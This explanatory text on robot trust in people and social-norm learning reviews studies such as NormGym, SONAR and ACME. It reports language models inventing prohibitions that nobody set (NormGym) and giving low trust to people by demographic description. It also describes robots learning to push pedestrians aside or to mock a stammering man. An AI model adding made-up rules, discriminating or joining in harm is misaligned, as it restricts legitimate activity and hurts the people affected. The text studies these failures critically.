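*A Unified Bi-directional Model for Natural and Artificial Trust in Human–Robot Collaboration* (Azevedo-Sa, Yang and colleagues, 2021) uses the same model for a person's trust in a robot and a robot's trust in a person. The model describes each task by the level of each ability it requires, from 0 to 1. It also keeps a range of plausible values for each of the trusted party's abilities, which can include honesty as well as skill. Each range starts at 0 to 1. Usually, success at a task raises the bottom of the range to the level the task required, and failure lowers the top to that level.

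Suppose the grandmother remembers where her glasses are, which requires a memory of 0.3, but not where she filed a letter, which requires 0.7. Her range for memory is now 0.3 to 0.7. For a robot, the model's trust is roughly the share of the range above the requirement, so for an object that requires 0.5 it is

(0.7 − 0.5)/(0.7 − 0.3) = 0.5.

Noticing that she is lying on the floor is a different ability, and her lost letter has no effect on it.

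The model's weak point is that a single failure can reduce trust to zero. The robot now has no trust in her memory for anything that requires more than 0.7. One success would raise the top of the range again, but a robot that doesn't trust her answers may stop asking for them. In an online experiment with 284 people, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues found that their model predicted human trust across different tasks better than earlier models did, but they tested the robot's trust in people only in simulation.

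### When the grandmother says she has fallen

A maker might prefer a simpler robot that keeps one score for each person and acts only on statements from people who score at least 70%. The grandmother's 58% comes entirely from statements about misplaced objects, but this robot would also ignore her if she called out "I have fallen".

Suppose ignoring a real fall does 100 units of harm and going to check does 1. If p is the probability that she has fallen, ignoring her does 100p units of harm on average, so the robot should check whenever p is above 1%. Even if only 5% of her calls are real, the robot should still check, because making 20 checks for each real fall would do 20 units of harm in total, while missing the fall would do 100.

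Wagner's conditions lead to the same conclusion. The robot loses 1 by going to check, whether or not she has fallen. If it carries on, it loses nothing if she is mistaken and 100 if she isn't, so it takes a risk by ignoring her. It can check without trusting her. Since she suffers the harm, the maker has to enter it in the matrix as the robot's own loss.

The answer depends on how much trouble a check causes. If the only way to check were to call her daughter home from work, counted as a loss of 10, the robot would need to be at least 10% sure. The maker should therefore give it an easy first step, such as going to look and asking her whether she is hurt.

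By the same calculation, even a person with a high score shouldn't be able to make every change without confirmation. Suppose the daughter is right about tablets 95% of the time, and a wrong change to the schedule does 100 units of harm. Accepting her change unconfirmed does 5 units of harm on average, so the robot should check with the pharmacy if the burden of checking is equivalent to 1 unit. It has even more reason to check a change from a shared account, because it can't tell whose score applies.

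### What a reliability score may decide

One score per person isn't enough. Each of Wagner's prison partners was reliable 90% of the time at one task and 10% at the other, so a robot that kept a single score for each would rate both at 50% and couldn't choose between them. But splitting the record too finely leaves little evidence on each topic. A few broad topics, such as where things are, what happened today and medicines, are probably a reasonable compromise for a family. The robot shouldn't score wishes at all, because the accuracy of the grandmother's memory is irrelevant when she says she doesn't want to go out.

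The maker also has to decide whether distrust fades. In the sticker model, old memories fade only when the robot uses them to judge a stranger, so only new helpful answers can outweigh its distrust of someone it knows. An alternative is to reduce all the counts by 10% a week. If the boy has misled the robot ten times out of ten, his score is 8%, and after 20 weeks without new evidence it rises to 31%. His mother's perfect record fades too, from 92% to 69%. Fading seems right for a household, because a child grows up and a grandmother's memory may get worse, or may be poor for only a week while she is ill. The robot should also test a distrusted person's harmless statements now and then, or it will never detect an improvement.

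Her score is in effect a record of her mental decline, so the robot shouldn't announce it in front of visitors or show it to everyone in the house. She, or someone she has chosen to help her, should be able to see the events behind it and contest them. If the boy had moved the glasses in two of the four cases that the robot counted against her, she was right in eight out of ten, and her score should be 75%.

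A robot that misjudges a person can also lose that person's trust. In an experiment reported in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), a robot worked with people who were either cautious or willing to take risks. When the robot misjudged their attitude to risk, people rated it less trustworthy and their trust declined over time.

Some requests should work however low the person's score is, as the table shows. (Who may give the robot orders in the first place is a separate question of permissions.)

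| What somebody says | Cost of wrongly disbelieving | Cost of wrongly believing | What a low score may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My glasses are in the kitchen" | A longer search | A wasted trip | Where the robot looks first |
| "I have fallen" or "I'm in pain" | Serious harm | An unnecessary check | Nothing, because the robot always checks |
| "Stop" or "Don't touch me" | Injury or distress | A delayed chore | Nothing, because the robot stops at once |
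| "Call my daughter" | A person cut off from help | An unwanted call | Nothing, because the robot always places the call |
| "The doctor has changed my tablets" | A missed change | A wrong dose | Nothing, because the robot seeks confirmation even from people with high scores |

### How distrust can turn into discrimination

To save time, a maker might ask a language model how far the robot should trust someone. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) had two models complete a sentence in which a factory robot states its trust in a person as low, medium or high. They changed only the description of the person.

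GPT-3.5 assigned low trust to people described as "gypsy", "blind", "mute" or "paralyzed". Mistral 7B, a small open model, assigned low trust to Black people, nonspeaking people and several nationalities, including Nigerian, Iraqi and American. Its differences between groups were smaller, since it gave low trust a probability of about 35% for almost everyone. Both models are now old, and the test involved no physical robot. The prompts included no other information about the person, whereas a home robot would usually have more. However, Azeem and colleagues point out that personal characteristics can enter a robot's prompt unintentionally, for instance through conversation or a vision system.

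*A closer look at how large language models trust humans* (2025) found that the models' trust depended more strongly and systematically on demographic characteristics than human participants' trust did. The pattern varied from model to model, so, as with cooperation, the maker has to test each version of the model it uses.

Learning could make such differences permanent. Suppose two care workers visit the grandmother, and each is right 80% of the time. The robot scores each worker as (correct statements + 1)/(tested statements + 2), so the first starts at 50%. The second starts at 20%, as if the robot had already caught her in three errors, because a language model associated her description with low trust. The robot acts on a statement only if the speaker scores at least 50%, and it finds out whether a statement was true only by acting on it. After ten statements, eight of them correct,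 the first worker has 75%. The second still has 20% because the robot has never tested anything she said. Its log contains no correct statements from her, and a supervisor could easily take this as confirmation that she is unreliable. If the robot had tested ten of her statements regardless of her score and found eight correct, she would have reached (8 + 1)/(13 + 2) = 60%, even with the three assumed errors counted against her.

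Distrust can also spread from one person to others who look similar. Wagner describes a robot that sorts its partners into types and uses a new partner's appearance to guess their type, which speeds up learning. If a few teenagers in school uniform misled such a robot on the way to the pharmacy, it might distrust the next pupil who tried to help it. It could also learn to distrust people because of their skin colour or wheelchair if either happened to match its bad experiences. An update trained on data from many homes could then spread the pattern to robots that had never had those experiences. The 2026 review by Vinanzi and colleagues includes work that goes further and estimates people's trustworthiness from their facial features, although these don't show whether somebody knows when the tablets are due.

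The robot may also record its own errors as other people's. If it mishears someone with a strong accent or speech slurred by a stroke, it may count a true statement as false. It should ask the person to confirm what it heard before changing their score.

To keep the robot from learning to distrust some groups of people more than others, its maker can give every stranger the same starting trust score and keep descriptions of people out of the part of the program that sets scores. The robot should also check a random sample of harmless statements from everyone, including people it distrusts. Before release, the maker can play the robot the same true statements in different voices and with different descriptions of the speaker, and count how often it disbelieves each group.

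## Teaching the norms of a home or public place

A robot can learn what a family allows by watching how people react to one another. If a father glares at his son for drumming on the table while someone is napping, the robot can tell that the boy has done something wrong, but not whether the rule is about drumming, tables, naps or noise in general. Before choosing how to teach such rules, the robot's maker needs to know how they differ from other things people regularly do.

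### Norms, preferences, habits and laws

Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, define a norm as an instruction to do or avoid something in a certain context, provided that enough people in the community follow it and demand that others do too. Queueing for coffee is a norm, but taking milk in it is only a common preference, because nobody demands it. They leave sanctions out of the definition because a community may never need them to maintain a norm. But a robot can't observe a silent demand, so for practical purposes it can treat something as a norm if breaking it would bring a reaction, even if nobody has broken it yet.

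A preference can turn into a norm when other people start to enforce it. Suppose a grandmother likes her armchair by the window, and her daughter scolds anyone who moves it. The family now has a norm, but it exists for the grandmother's sake, so the robot can move the chair if she asks. Her permission wouldn't be enough if the family kept the chair there to leave a doorway clear for everyone.

Habits are harder to recognise because a habit and a well-kept norm can look the same. For example, everyone in a family might come in through the back door. Nobody has been scolded for using the front door, but nobody has used it either. The robot can't tell by watching whether the front door is off limits or just further from the car. It should ask, since the only other way to find out is to use the front door and see whether anyone objects.

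A law applies even if the neighbours don't care about it. Suppose the law tells pedestrians and delivery robots to wait at a red light, but everyone on the family's street crosses when no car is coming. The robot should still wait, and its maker should store legal rules where observed behaviour can't overwrite them. Neighbours who tolerate each other crossing on red also might not tolerate a robot doing it.

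Norms depend heavily on context. In preliminary research by Malle and colleagues, people named the norms for everyday scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path, and 95% of these norms applied to only one scene. Norms also vary in strength, from things people frown on to things they forbid. Malle and colleagues therefore describe a format that gives each action in each context a number from 0 (forbidden) through 0.5 (optional) to 1 (required), with a margin of uncertainty that reflects how widely people follow the norm. For example, noise during the nap might get 0.05 with a narrow margin, and phones at dinner 0.3 with a wide one, because the girl keeps using hers.

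### Four ways to give a robot norms

Suppose the family has a rule about walking on the carpet between the sofa and the television. The table shows what the robot could learn about the carpet in each of four ways.

| Method | What the robot could learn | What the method misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rules written in advance | Whatever the maker or the family thought to write down | Rules that nobody thinks to mention, and what vague words mean in this house |
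| Demonstrations | People usually walk round the carpet | Whether they do so because of a rule, a habit or the furniture |
| Knowledge in a language model | People in general dislike muddy carpets and blocked televisions | Rules peculiar to this family |
| Inference from sanctions | Somebody objected when the boy walked across | Rules that nobody breaks, and most things that people ought to do |

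Written rules work from the first day, and the maker can inspect them. But they all leave out much of the context. "Keep quiet during the nap" works only if the robot can recognise a nap and can determine whether the washing machine counts as noise.

Demonstrations are better at showing what people should do than what they shouldn't, because somebody who obeys a prohibition usually does nothing visible. Demonstrations also include behaviour that comes from desires rather than norms. Malle and colleagues give the example of a hot beach, where many people queue for ice cream and eat it, but only the queueing follows a norm. A robot could tentatively infer this because people queue in much the same way, and because waiting is inconvenient for them but benefits others. Methods that infer goals from behaviour usually don't use such clues. They can also fail to distinguish roles, so a robot watching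 a classroom may conclude that the teacher keeps breaking the rules.

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about how people behave, which may help a robot avoid obvious mistakes, but that text can't include a rule that one family made up for its own home last year.

Sanctions are the most direct evidence that people care about a rule, but they are rare where people behave well. Praise is rarer still, since people don't usually praise someone for queueing. A robot that learns from reactions to its own behaviour also has to misbehave before anyone can correct it. Malle and colleagues don't want robots to experiment on people like this. They recommend that designers supply a starting set of norms and that the robot add to it from instruction, observation and people's reactions, asking for advice when it needs to.

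### SONAR, a combined architecture

*SONAR* (Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad, 2024) describes a control program that combines written rules, a language model and some learning. In a conversation, it works roughly as follows.

1. Cameras, microphones and other sensors supply facts, such as a visible face and its distance.
2. Fuzzy rules turn these facts into a social interpretation. In a fuzzy rule, a value can belong partly to several categories, so 2 metres might count as a low distance to a degree of 0.8 and a medium one to a degree of 0.2. A low distance suggests a personal conversation.
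3. Obligations and prohibitions determine what the robot should do. Each consists of a condition, a label that marks it as an obligation or a prohibition, and an action or goal. One of them obliges the robot to greet anyone at a social distance whom it hasn't greeted yet.
4. The language model writes what the robot will say, and more fuzzy rules decide how it says it, for instance in a low voice if the conversation is personal.

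Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad tested the program on a Nao robot with 25 adults, most of them PhD students or researchers at Delft University of Technology. Each participant talked to two versions of the robot in random order, one that used the rules and one that just replied to whatever the person said. Participants had to greet the robot, put on a captain's hat, confide a secret, show interest in an object and say goodbye. The version with the rules responded as intended in 77% of cases on average. It did so for all 25 participants when they put on the hat, and for 13 when they showed interest in an object. Its average accuracy, which also counts responses at the wrong moment as errors, was 63%.

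A written rule can go wrong in practice. A robot in one study was supposed to defer to a captain, but its rule treated any visible captain's hat as a sign that it was talking to one. It became deferential at the wrong moment eleven times, in some cases because it had detected the hat lying on the table. Its rules also required it to call a captain "Sir", although 13 of the 25 participants were women.

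Participants rated the version with the rules as more considerate and its behaviour as more appropriate. However, this version also asked questions and followed people's gaze, so it's unclear how much of the difference came from the norms. People were also more willing to follow this version's advice. Dell’Anna and Jamshidnejad claim that it earned more trust, but their questionnaire showed no significant difference in trust itself.

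They switched off norm learning for the trial because it needs more data than one session provides. When learning is on, the program adjusts what words like "medium" mean. Suppose the robot has a rule to keep a medium distance in conversation, with "medium" initially centred on 1.2 metres. If it detects family members talking at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 metres, it moves the centre towards their average of 0.8. These numbers are illustrative, and the program would wait for more observations. Dell’Anna and Jamshidnejad report that in simulations of two invented societies, this method learned adequate behaviour from fairly little data.

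The method can't discover a new rule, so a robot that starts without a carpet rule will never learn one. It also assumes that people stand where they think they should. A robot that learns from people in a cramped kitchen may stand uncomfortably close to them in rooms with more space.

### Unwritten rules at a crossing

*Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares language models, imitation and written principles on the same task. In the experiment, 96 people played 3,456 short games in which one player controlled a pedestrian and the other a vehicle approaching the same crossing. Each player started with 50 points, lost points for changing speed and gained another 50 for crossing first. If they collided, the vehicle's player finished with −100 points and the pedestrian's with −150.

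The researchers then gave five small, fast language models a description of the game but no advice on how to play. The models were too slow to play live, so each took over from a recorded player for two seconds at a time while the opponent's recorded movements continued. Four of the five raised the estimated risk of a collision above the human level. GPT-5.4-Mini lowered it, but was also less likely to cross first.

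By comparing good games with bad ones, Yang and colleagues arrived at three principles:

- Outcome predictability: both players can tell early on who will go first.
- Value alignment: one player claims priority and the other yields, rather than both rushing or both hanging back.
- Advantage awareness: the player in the better position goes first.

With the principles in their prompts, all five models balanced safety and speed better. For live games against people, the researchers trained small, fast programs to copy one model's decisions under different prompts. The program trained on decisions from the prompt with the principles achieved nearly four times the combined score of the one trained on decisions from the prompt without advice, and 43% more than pairs of people had earned in the original games.

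Most of this improvement may not require the principles. Another program copied the model's behavior when the model was prompted only to put avoiding a collision ahead of crossing first. The program with the principles scored only 12% more than this cautious one, so the cautious one also beat the human pairs, by about 28%.

The researchers also trained programs to imitate the human players directly. In simulated games, none did as well as the program with the principles. The one trained only on the best games did worse than those trained on a wider range, and Yang and colleagues suggest that it had no examples of how to recover from a bad start. Similarly, a home robot might not learn how to recover from mistakes if its family demonstrates only perfect behaviour.

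The principles that Yang and colleagues call social norms are closer to a strategy for crossing efficiently, since nobody in the game disapproved of players who ignored them. Advantage awareness is also more troubling than it sounds. Even when both sides started from equal positions and speeds, the vehicle, which had less to lose from a collision, tended to go first. A pavement robot that learned this would go first and leave people to make way because they are easier to hurt. Whether a robot should follow every norm it can learn is a separate question.

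### Inferring a rule from a reproof

A robot can use Bayes' theorem to work out which rule a reaction supports. It multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by how likely the reaction would be if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so they add up to 100%.

The robot considers three hypotheses about the carpet: people must never cross it, they must not cross it while the television is on, or there is no rule. It starts by giving each the same probability. Suppose, for illustration, that people object to 70% of violations and 2% of innocent acts. The boy crosses the carpet while the television is on, and his father objects. Later the mother crosses it while the television is off, and nobody objects.

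| Hypothesis | Chance of the reproof, television on | Chance of no reproof, television off | Product | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never cross | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.210 | 23% |
| Don't cross while the television is on | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.686 | 75% |
| No rule | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.020 | 2% |

The reproof makes the no-rule hypothesis very unlikely, but it fits the other two equally well. The mother's crossing helps distinguish between those two, but it isn't conclusive, because people let three violations in ten pass without comment.

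The robot still has to decide whether to cross. If the penalty is 1 for walking round and 10 for breaking a rule, crossing with the television off has an average penalty of 2.3, so the robot should walk round. It can learn more without breaking a rule itself by watching other people. If it sees someone cross without being scolded while the television is off, the probability of "never cross" falls to 8%. The average penalty for crossing is then about 0.8, so the robot can take the short way.

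A robot can also learn a rule by watching people obey it. Suppose it has seen only the boy's reproof, so that "never cross" and the television rule each have a probability of 49%. Suppose also that people take the short way 80% of the time when it is allowed and 10% of the time when it is not. If the girl now walks round the carpet with the television off, the probability of "never cross" rises to 81%, although nobody has reproved her. The robot should also consider that she may just have a habit of walking round.

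The result depends on how readily people complain. If the family complained about 20% of innocent acts instead of 2%, the same two events would leave a 17% probability that there was no rule. The robot should estimate this rate separately for each person, just as it estimates how reliable their statements are.

A more serious problem is that the true rule may not be on the list. If the father was objecting to the boy's muddy shoes, the robot is now 75% sure of a television rule that doesn't exist. Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil (2017), in *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*, call this an illusory norm, one that an agent accepts even though people neither follow it nor expect others to.

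A longer list helps but soon becomes unmanageable. Suppose ten yes-or-no facts might matter, such as whether the television is on, the shoes are muddy or the grandmother is asleep. A prohibition can require each fact to be true, require it to be false or ignore it, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible rules for one carpet. People seem to consider only a few plausible ones. A language model might suggest these to the robot, provided the robot can learn from what it then sees.

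### What NormGym found

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can learn an unfamiliar norm when placed among simulated agents that already follow it. Its 50 norms were deliberately arbitrary, so that no model could know them from its training. Twelve concern where agents may go, such as a rule that everyone must leave by the left door. Eleven concern how or when agents move, such as never moving on two turns in a row. Sixteen prescribe the shape of a queue, and 11 govern who gets which door, seat or space.

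1. The model controls a newcomer in a café drawn as a grid, with five to nine other agents, for 200 steps. At least one of the others doesn't know the norm and breaks it.
2. The newcomer has errands, such as taking a seat and then leaving. Nothing stops it from breaking the norm, but any agent that does so gets a red cross for one step. The newcomer gains 10 points for each goal and loses 20 for each violation.
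3. At every step, the model can revise a written statement of what it thinks the norm is, with a confidence score.
4. The researchers then freeze the last statement and give the newcomer three new tasks in the café and three in a layout it hasn't seen, such as a library or a bank. They arrange each task so that the shortest route breaks the norm.

The main measure is joint success, the percentage of tasks in which the newcomer reaches both its goals without a single violation.

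| Who or what controlled the newcomer | Same café | New layout |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Best of four small open models | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| Better of two trial-and-error learners | 12.7% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the norm in advance | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best person for each norm (25 norms) | 88.0% | 88.0% |

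Opus 5, the strongest model, reached 95.7% of its goals in the café, so the errands themselves were easy for it. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about twice as often when the researchers gave it the norm as when it had to learn it, so its main difficulty was learning the norm rather than following it. The trial-and-error learners did badly even though each trained for a million steps on every norm.

The 88% human result counts only the best person's performance on each norm. Fifty people each tried two norms from a random selection of 25, so about four people attempted each one. If each of four people had an even chance of mastering a norm, at least one would do so 94% of the time. The result shows that people can solve most of the tasks, which is what Li and colleagues wanted to check, but not that an average person would beat Opus 5.

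The models' statements of the norm improved most after they broke it themselves, less after they saw another agent break it, and hardly at all when other agents complied. The stronger models made most of their progress in the first 50 steps and then stalled, although they kept breaking the norm. Human participants, by contrast, said they relied mostly on watching others, or on both that and their own experience.

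NormGym marks every norm violation with a red cross. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly inferred that agents had to stay more than six squares away from members of other groups. Between steps 40 and 96, other agents broke this supposed rule 173 times without getting a cross. Any one of these moves should have been enough to refute the rule, but the model revised it only after receiving a penalty itself.

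The design of the test may exaggerate this weakness. The model's memory held the last ten steps and a few older ones with a sanction, so compliant behaviour soon dropped out of it. According to the appendix, the prompt also described the newcomer's own sanctions in words, while other agents' red crosses appeared in the picture. A robot with a better record of what people do might learn more from them.

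If the weakness persists, it will be a nuisance in homes and a bigger problem in public places. A robot that learns only from its own mistakes will annoy a family at least once for each rule it learns. On a pavement, it may annoy hundreds of people before one of them complains.

The models also invented rules. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol sort the rules in each model's final statements, and 43% of those from Opus 5 were neither part of the real norm nor implied by it. In one case, Opus 5 correctly described a bent queue but added that agents had to avoid areas around the queue and the doorways. A home robot that collected such prohibitions would avoid more and more of the house, and the family might think it was faulty.

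To test whether GPT-5.6 Sol was only copying the other agents, the researchers took eight norms it had mastered and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. The model still succeeded every time on six of the eight norms. On one of the other two, it took the pauses to be queueing etiquette and missed the rule about a forbidden door.

Training helped only a little. A small model that had never succeeded before practised on 33 of the norms, then reached a success rate of at most 13.7% on the other 17. It still hardly learned from other agents' behaviour.

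### From a grid to a living room

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their test simplifies social life. The norm never changes, the other agents follow scripts, and every violation brings an immediate public sanction. In a living room, the father may wait until the programme ends before he says anything, and he may be frowning at the football score rather than at the robot. The grandmother may be too polite to complain. The robot also has to recognise a frown before it can learn from it, whereas NormGym marks each violation with a red cross.

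The carpet example shows that a robot can learn a norm from fewer observations when people reprove violations more consistently. After the boy's reproof, "never cross" and the television rule are equally likely. If people reproved every violation, one unreproved crossing with the television off would rule out "never cross". If they reprove 70% of violations, the robot needs to see three such crossings before the television rule is at least 19 times as likely as "never cross". If they reprove only 20%, it needs to see 15.

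In another respect, a home may be easier than NormGym because families don't usually make up rules at random. A language model might guess, for example, that people dislike having their view of the television blocked. The score of 55.3% therefore mainly shows how far even the strongest model tested falls short when it can't rely on common sense, and doesn't predict how well a robot would learn a family's rules.

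For now, a maker should rely on people to state the rules where possible, because the tested model followed a stated norm much better than one it had to discover. The family can go through the main rules when the robot arrives. In a shop or care home, the staff can do this, since passers-by have no time to explain. After that, if someone tells the robot off, it should stop at once and ask about it later. It should list the rules it has learned in plain sentences, each with the event that led to it, so that the family can delete any that aren't real rules.

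When the programme is over, the robot could ask the father whether he objects to the boy crossing the carpet at any time or only while the television is on. Suppose he gives the right answer 90% of the time and names each of the other two hypotheses 5% of the time. If he says it was the television, the probability of that rule rises from 75% to 98%. The robot should also let him give a different reason, such as the shoes.

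## Handling norms that conflict or do harm

Even a robot that has correctly learned every house rule can't always follow them all. Suppose that on Fridays the helper robot takes the grandmother to a day centre where half the visitors want music after lunch and half expect quiet. On the way home it meets neighbours who never agreed to the family's rules. In another household, a robot may correctly learn a custom of making fun of one particular person.

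At the day centre, the robot can avoid some conflicts by treating people individually. It can wave to one visitor and leave another alone because she dislikes talking machines. But it can't play music for one visitor and keep the same room quiet for another. If nobody wants to move the music next door, the staff, not the robot, should choose, because they are responsible for the room.

### How people walk in four countries

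*ACME* (Marpally, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest comparison of how people and robots share space. Its dataset records robots and pedestrians at seven university campuses and a science museum, spread across Singapore, Japan, the United States, Spain and Germany. People steered the robots, sometimes from a distance so that the robots seemed to drive themselves. The dataset includes 29 hours of recordings from the robots and 43.5 hours from overhead cameras. The Spanish site had no overhead camera, so the comparisons of pedestrians cover only the other four countries.

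The researchers studied which side people passed on when two moving pedestrians came within 4 metres of each other. People in Germany and the United States mostly passed on the right. In Singapore and at the Japanese museum, they tended to pass on the left in open areas and wide corridors, but the tendency was less clear in narrow corridors. At the busier Asian sites, people also followed one another closely in lanes. A robot in Japan that always kept left would therefore be following a less reliable rule in narrow corridors than in wide ones.

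Other differences may have little to do with culture. People walked slowly at the museum, where they stopped to look at exhibits, and faster at the German site, where all recording was outdoors. In open areas, people in every country left similar distances in front of them. They left less room at their sides in corridors than in open areas. Marpally and colleagues warn against attributing differences in side distance to culture, because corridors vary in width.

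The effect of the robot's body is even harder to isolate, because each site used only one robot, a robot dog at most 40 centimetres tall in Singapore and a 1.33-metre service robot in Spain. Both could play phrases such as "Excuse me" and "Attention, robot here". Operators in Singapore used the warning across a wider range of crowd conditions, which fits the researchers' explanation that people easily overlook a small robot. But the crowds, buildings and operators also differed. The researchers hope to run several robots at the same location, which would separate these effects.

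The dataset does show that software can lose accuracy when it is used in a new place. The researchers tested five programs that predict where a pedestrian will be 4.8 seconds later, all trained on two older and much smaller datasets. The best of 20 guesses missed by an average of about 0.5 metres on the older data and about 1.2 metres for moving pedestrians in the new recordings. A maker that tests its robot only in its home city could easily overlook this loss of accuracy.

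These measurements don't show whether passing on the right is a norm or a habit. To find out, researchers would have to record how people react when a robot passes on the other side.

### Culturally adapted robots in care homes

*The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial* (Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a robot helps people more if it starts with knowledge of their culture. The trial took place in eight care homes in England and one in Japan. The 33 residents who completed it were 82 on average. Fifteen described their culture as English, 15 as Indian and three as Japanese.

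The researchers randomly assigned residents to three groups. Two groups got a Pepper robot for six sessions of up to three hours over two weeks, and could use it to talk, play games, listen to music or call relatives. The third group received their usual care. The adapted robot started with knowledge about the resident's culture, so it might wave to an English resident and bring up football. According to *The CARESSES study protocol*, the comparison robot had the same functions but started with more limited, general knowledge, so it might bow to the same resident and ask about sumo wrestling. In the second week, both robots adjusted to what each person had told them.

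| | Adapted robot (12 people) | Comparison robot (11) | Usual care (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional wellbeing before (0–100) | 83.0 | 74.2 | 82.8 |
| Emotional wellbeing after | 89.3 | 74.9 | 67.6 |
| Robot's cultural competence after one week (0–28) | 20.8 | 19.5 | – |
| Robot's cultural competence after two weeks | 22.4 | 21.3 | – |

After adjustment for starting scores, emotional wellbeing was significantly better with the adapted robot than with usual care (p = 0.019), and also better in the two robot groups combined (p = 0.031). The effect sizes look large, with group membership accounting for about 26% of the remaining variation in the first comparison and 15% in the second (partial eta squared).

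But most of the difference came from the 15-point fall in the usual-care group. Papadopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that some of those residents may have felt worse because their neighbours got a robot and they didn't. The researchers also compared the groups on 12 measures of health and loneliness. If the measures were independent, which they aren't quite, the chance of at least one significant result would be 46% even if the robots had no effect. Loneliness didn't change significantly.

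The researchers report no significant difference between the two robots, the comparison that matters most for cultural adaptation. Residents' ratings of cultural competence rose by 1.6 points for the adapted robot and 1.8 for the other. The groups were so small that the study could have missed an advantage for the adapted robot. But the similar rise suggests that learning about the individual may help at least as much as starting with a cultural profile.

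### Why nationality is a poor guide

The care home residents chose their own cultural identity. Fifteen of them lived in England and described themselves as primarily Indian. A robot that chose profiles by location would have started with the wrong one for each of them, and a robot that chose by passport might have too.

Guessing from appearance adds a second source of error. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of people from one country like a robot to bow and only 20% of people from another do. Equal numbers of both visit the day centre, and the robot correctly guesses which country a visitor comes from 70% of the time. Of the people it bows to,

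0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%

like it. The robot gets the other 38% wrong, even though its national averages are perfect. It would do better to ask each visitor once how they like to be greeted and remember the answer. The same caution applies to the country differences in how people treat cooperative machines, since they don't show whether the next Japanese pedestrian will let a robot pass.

Averages are more useful for conventions that depend on the place. A German tourist in Tokyo has to walk through crowds that mostly keep left, and so does a robot. The robot should therefore learn which side to pass on from how most people there walk, but learn each person's preferred greeting individually.

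### A household's rule and a neighbour's lift

Bystanders pose a different problem because they have no say in the household's rules. In Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015), the psychologist Bertram Malle mentions the roboticist AJung Moon's work on a delivery robot and a person who both need the same lift. Moon was developing a method to identify the norms of groups with different values so that developers could program robots to follow them.

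Suppose the family has told the helper robot to bring groceries straight home, but the lift has room for either the robot or a neighbour with a pram. Families who own robots might agree that whoever arrived first should take the lift, while people with prams might not. A researcher can therefore decide the result in advance by choosing whom to ask.

A simple principle covers many such cases: a household can accept disadvantages for itself but not on somebody else's behalf. The family can live with late groceries, so the robot should let the neighbour go first. If it is carrying medicine the grandmother needs at once, it can ask to go first.

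### Learning ethics from acceptance alone

The hardest cases arise when everyone around the robot agrees on a harmful norm. *From social interaction to ethical AI* (Rolf, Crook and Steil, 2018) outlines how machines could learn acceptable conduct from people's feedback, and these cases are a good test of that proposal.

*From social interaction to ethical AI*, the abstract of a University of Oxford talk, argues for looking at the problem of ethical machines strictly in terms of acceptable behaviour, not ideal ethics. A designer can make sure that an ordinary product behaves ethically before anyone uses it, but that doesn't work in the same way for a machine that keeps changing through contact with people. Much of the debate about machine ethics also concerns dilemmas on which people themselves disagree, so it gives the machine no agreed standard to meet. The machine can at least learn what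 people find acceptable from their reactions.

Rolf and colleagues don't think plain reward learning is enough. They suggest giving machines something like needs, which would link rewards to higher-level goals and shape what a machine does and communicates. Their paper is a research plan, so the only way to judge it for now is to work through cases.

If a family of five routinely mocks an uncle for his stammer, a robot that learns from the family's average reaction will learn to mock him too. When it imitates him, the other four laugh (+1 each) and he looks at the floor (0), so the average is 0.8. If he objects (−1), the average is still 0.6. His objection would have to count for more than four laughs to make the average negative. But a robot that gave every objection that much weight would also let a six-year-old cancel his bath against the wishes of the other four. The robot has to treat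 humiliation differently from a bath, and it can't learn to do so from the reactions alone.

A crowd in a square might find it funny when the robot falls over, and start pushing it and laughing. A robot that learns from approval will then start to fall more easily. Whether or not anyone can wrong a robot, the pushing endangers the toddler standing next to it and the grandmother's tablets it is carrying. Malle argues that a well-built robot will have no selfish interests. If he is right, its reason to leave has to be protecting other people and their property, and it won't learn that from the crowd's laughter.

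Defenders can reply that the family and the crowd don't represent society as a whole. A robot that also learned from thousands of other homes would find that most people disapprove of mocking a stammer or knocking over somebody's robot. They can add that a company's staff write its list of forbidden acts, and that their judgement isn't obviously better than the public's.

This reply protects the uncle, but it also threatens harmless customs. The robot has to overrule his family about the mockery and obey another family about its carpet, although both families differ from most people. Defenders could also ask the public which household rules outsiders may overrule. That might work where the public disapproves of the harm. But if most people in a country thought it normal to lock confused old people in their rooms, the robot would learn to do the same. Opinion might change later, but until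 then those people would have no protection.

The point about the company's staff is harder to answer. It is a good reason for a maker to publish its list of forbidden acts and let outsiders challenge it, particularly people who depend on the list for protection. But it doesn't justify letting a robot change the list because the people in the room laugh.

### What learned norms leave out

In *Moral Competence in Social Robots*, Malle and Scheutz (2014) treat knowing norms as only part of human moral competence. Their framework has four components, and they ask how an artificial agent could acquire each. The uncle's case shows what each component could contribute.

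- A system of norms, and the language to talk about them: the robot knows that this family mocks the uncle and that people generally consider mockery unkind.
- Moral cognition and affect: it recognises that the imitation hurts him, even though he says nothing.
- Moral decision making and action: it stops imitating him but goes on doing the family's laundry.
- Moral communication: it tells the family why it has stopped, so they can argue with it.

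A robot with these abilities could also handle exceptions. Malle writes in Robohub that people know when they may break a norm, for example because another norm overrides it. Such a robot would normally keep off the carpet but would cross it to reach someone who had fallen.

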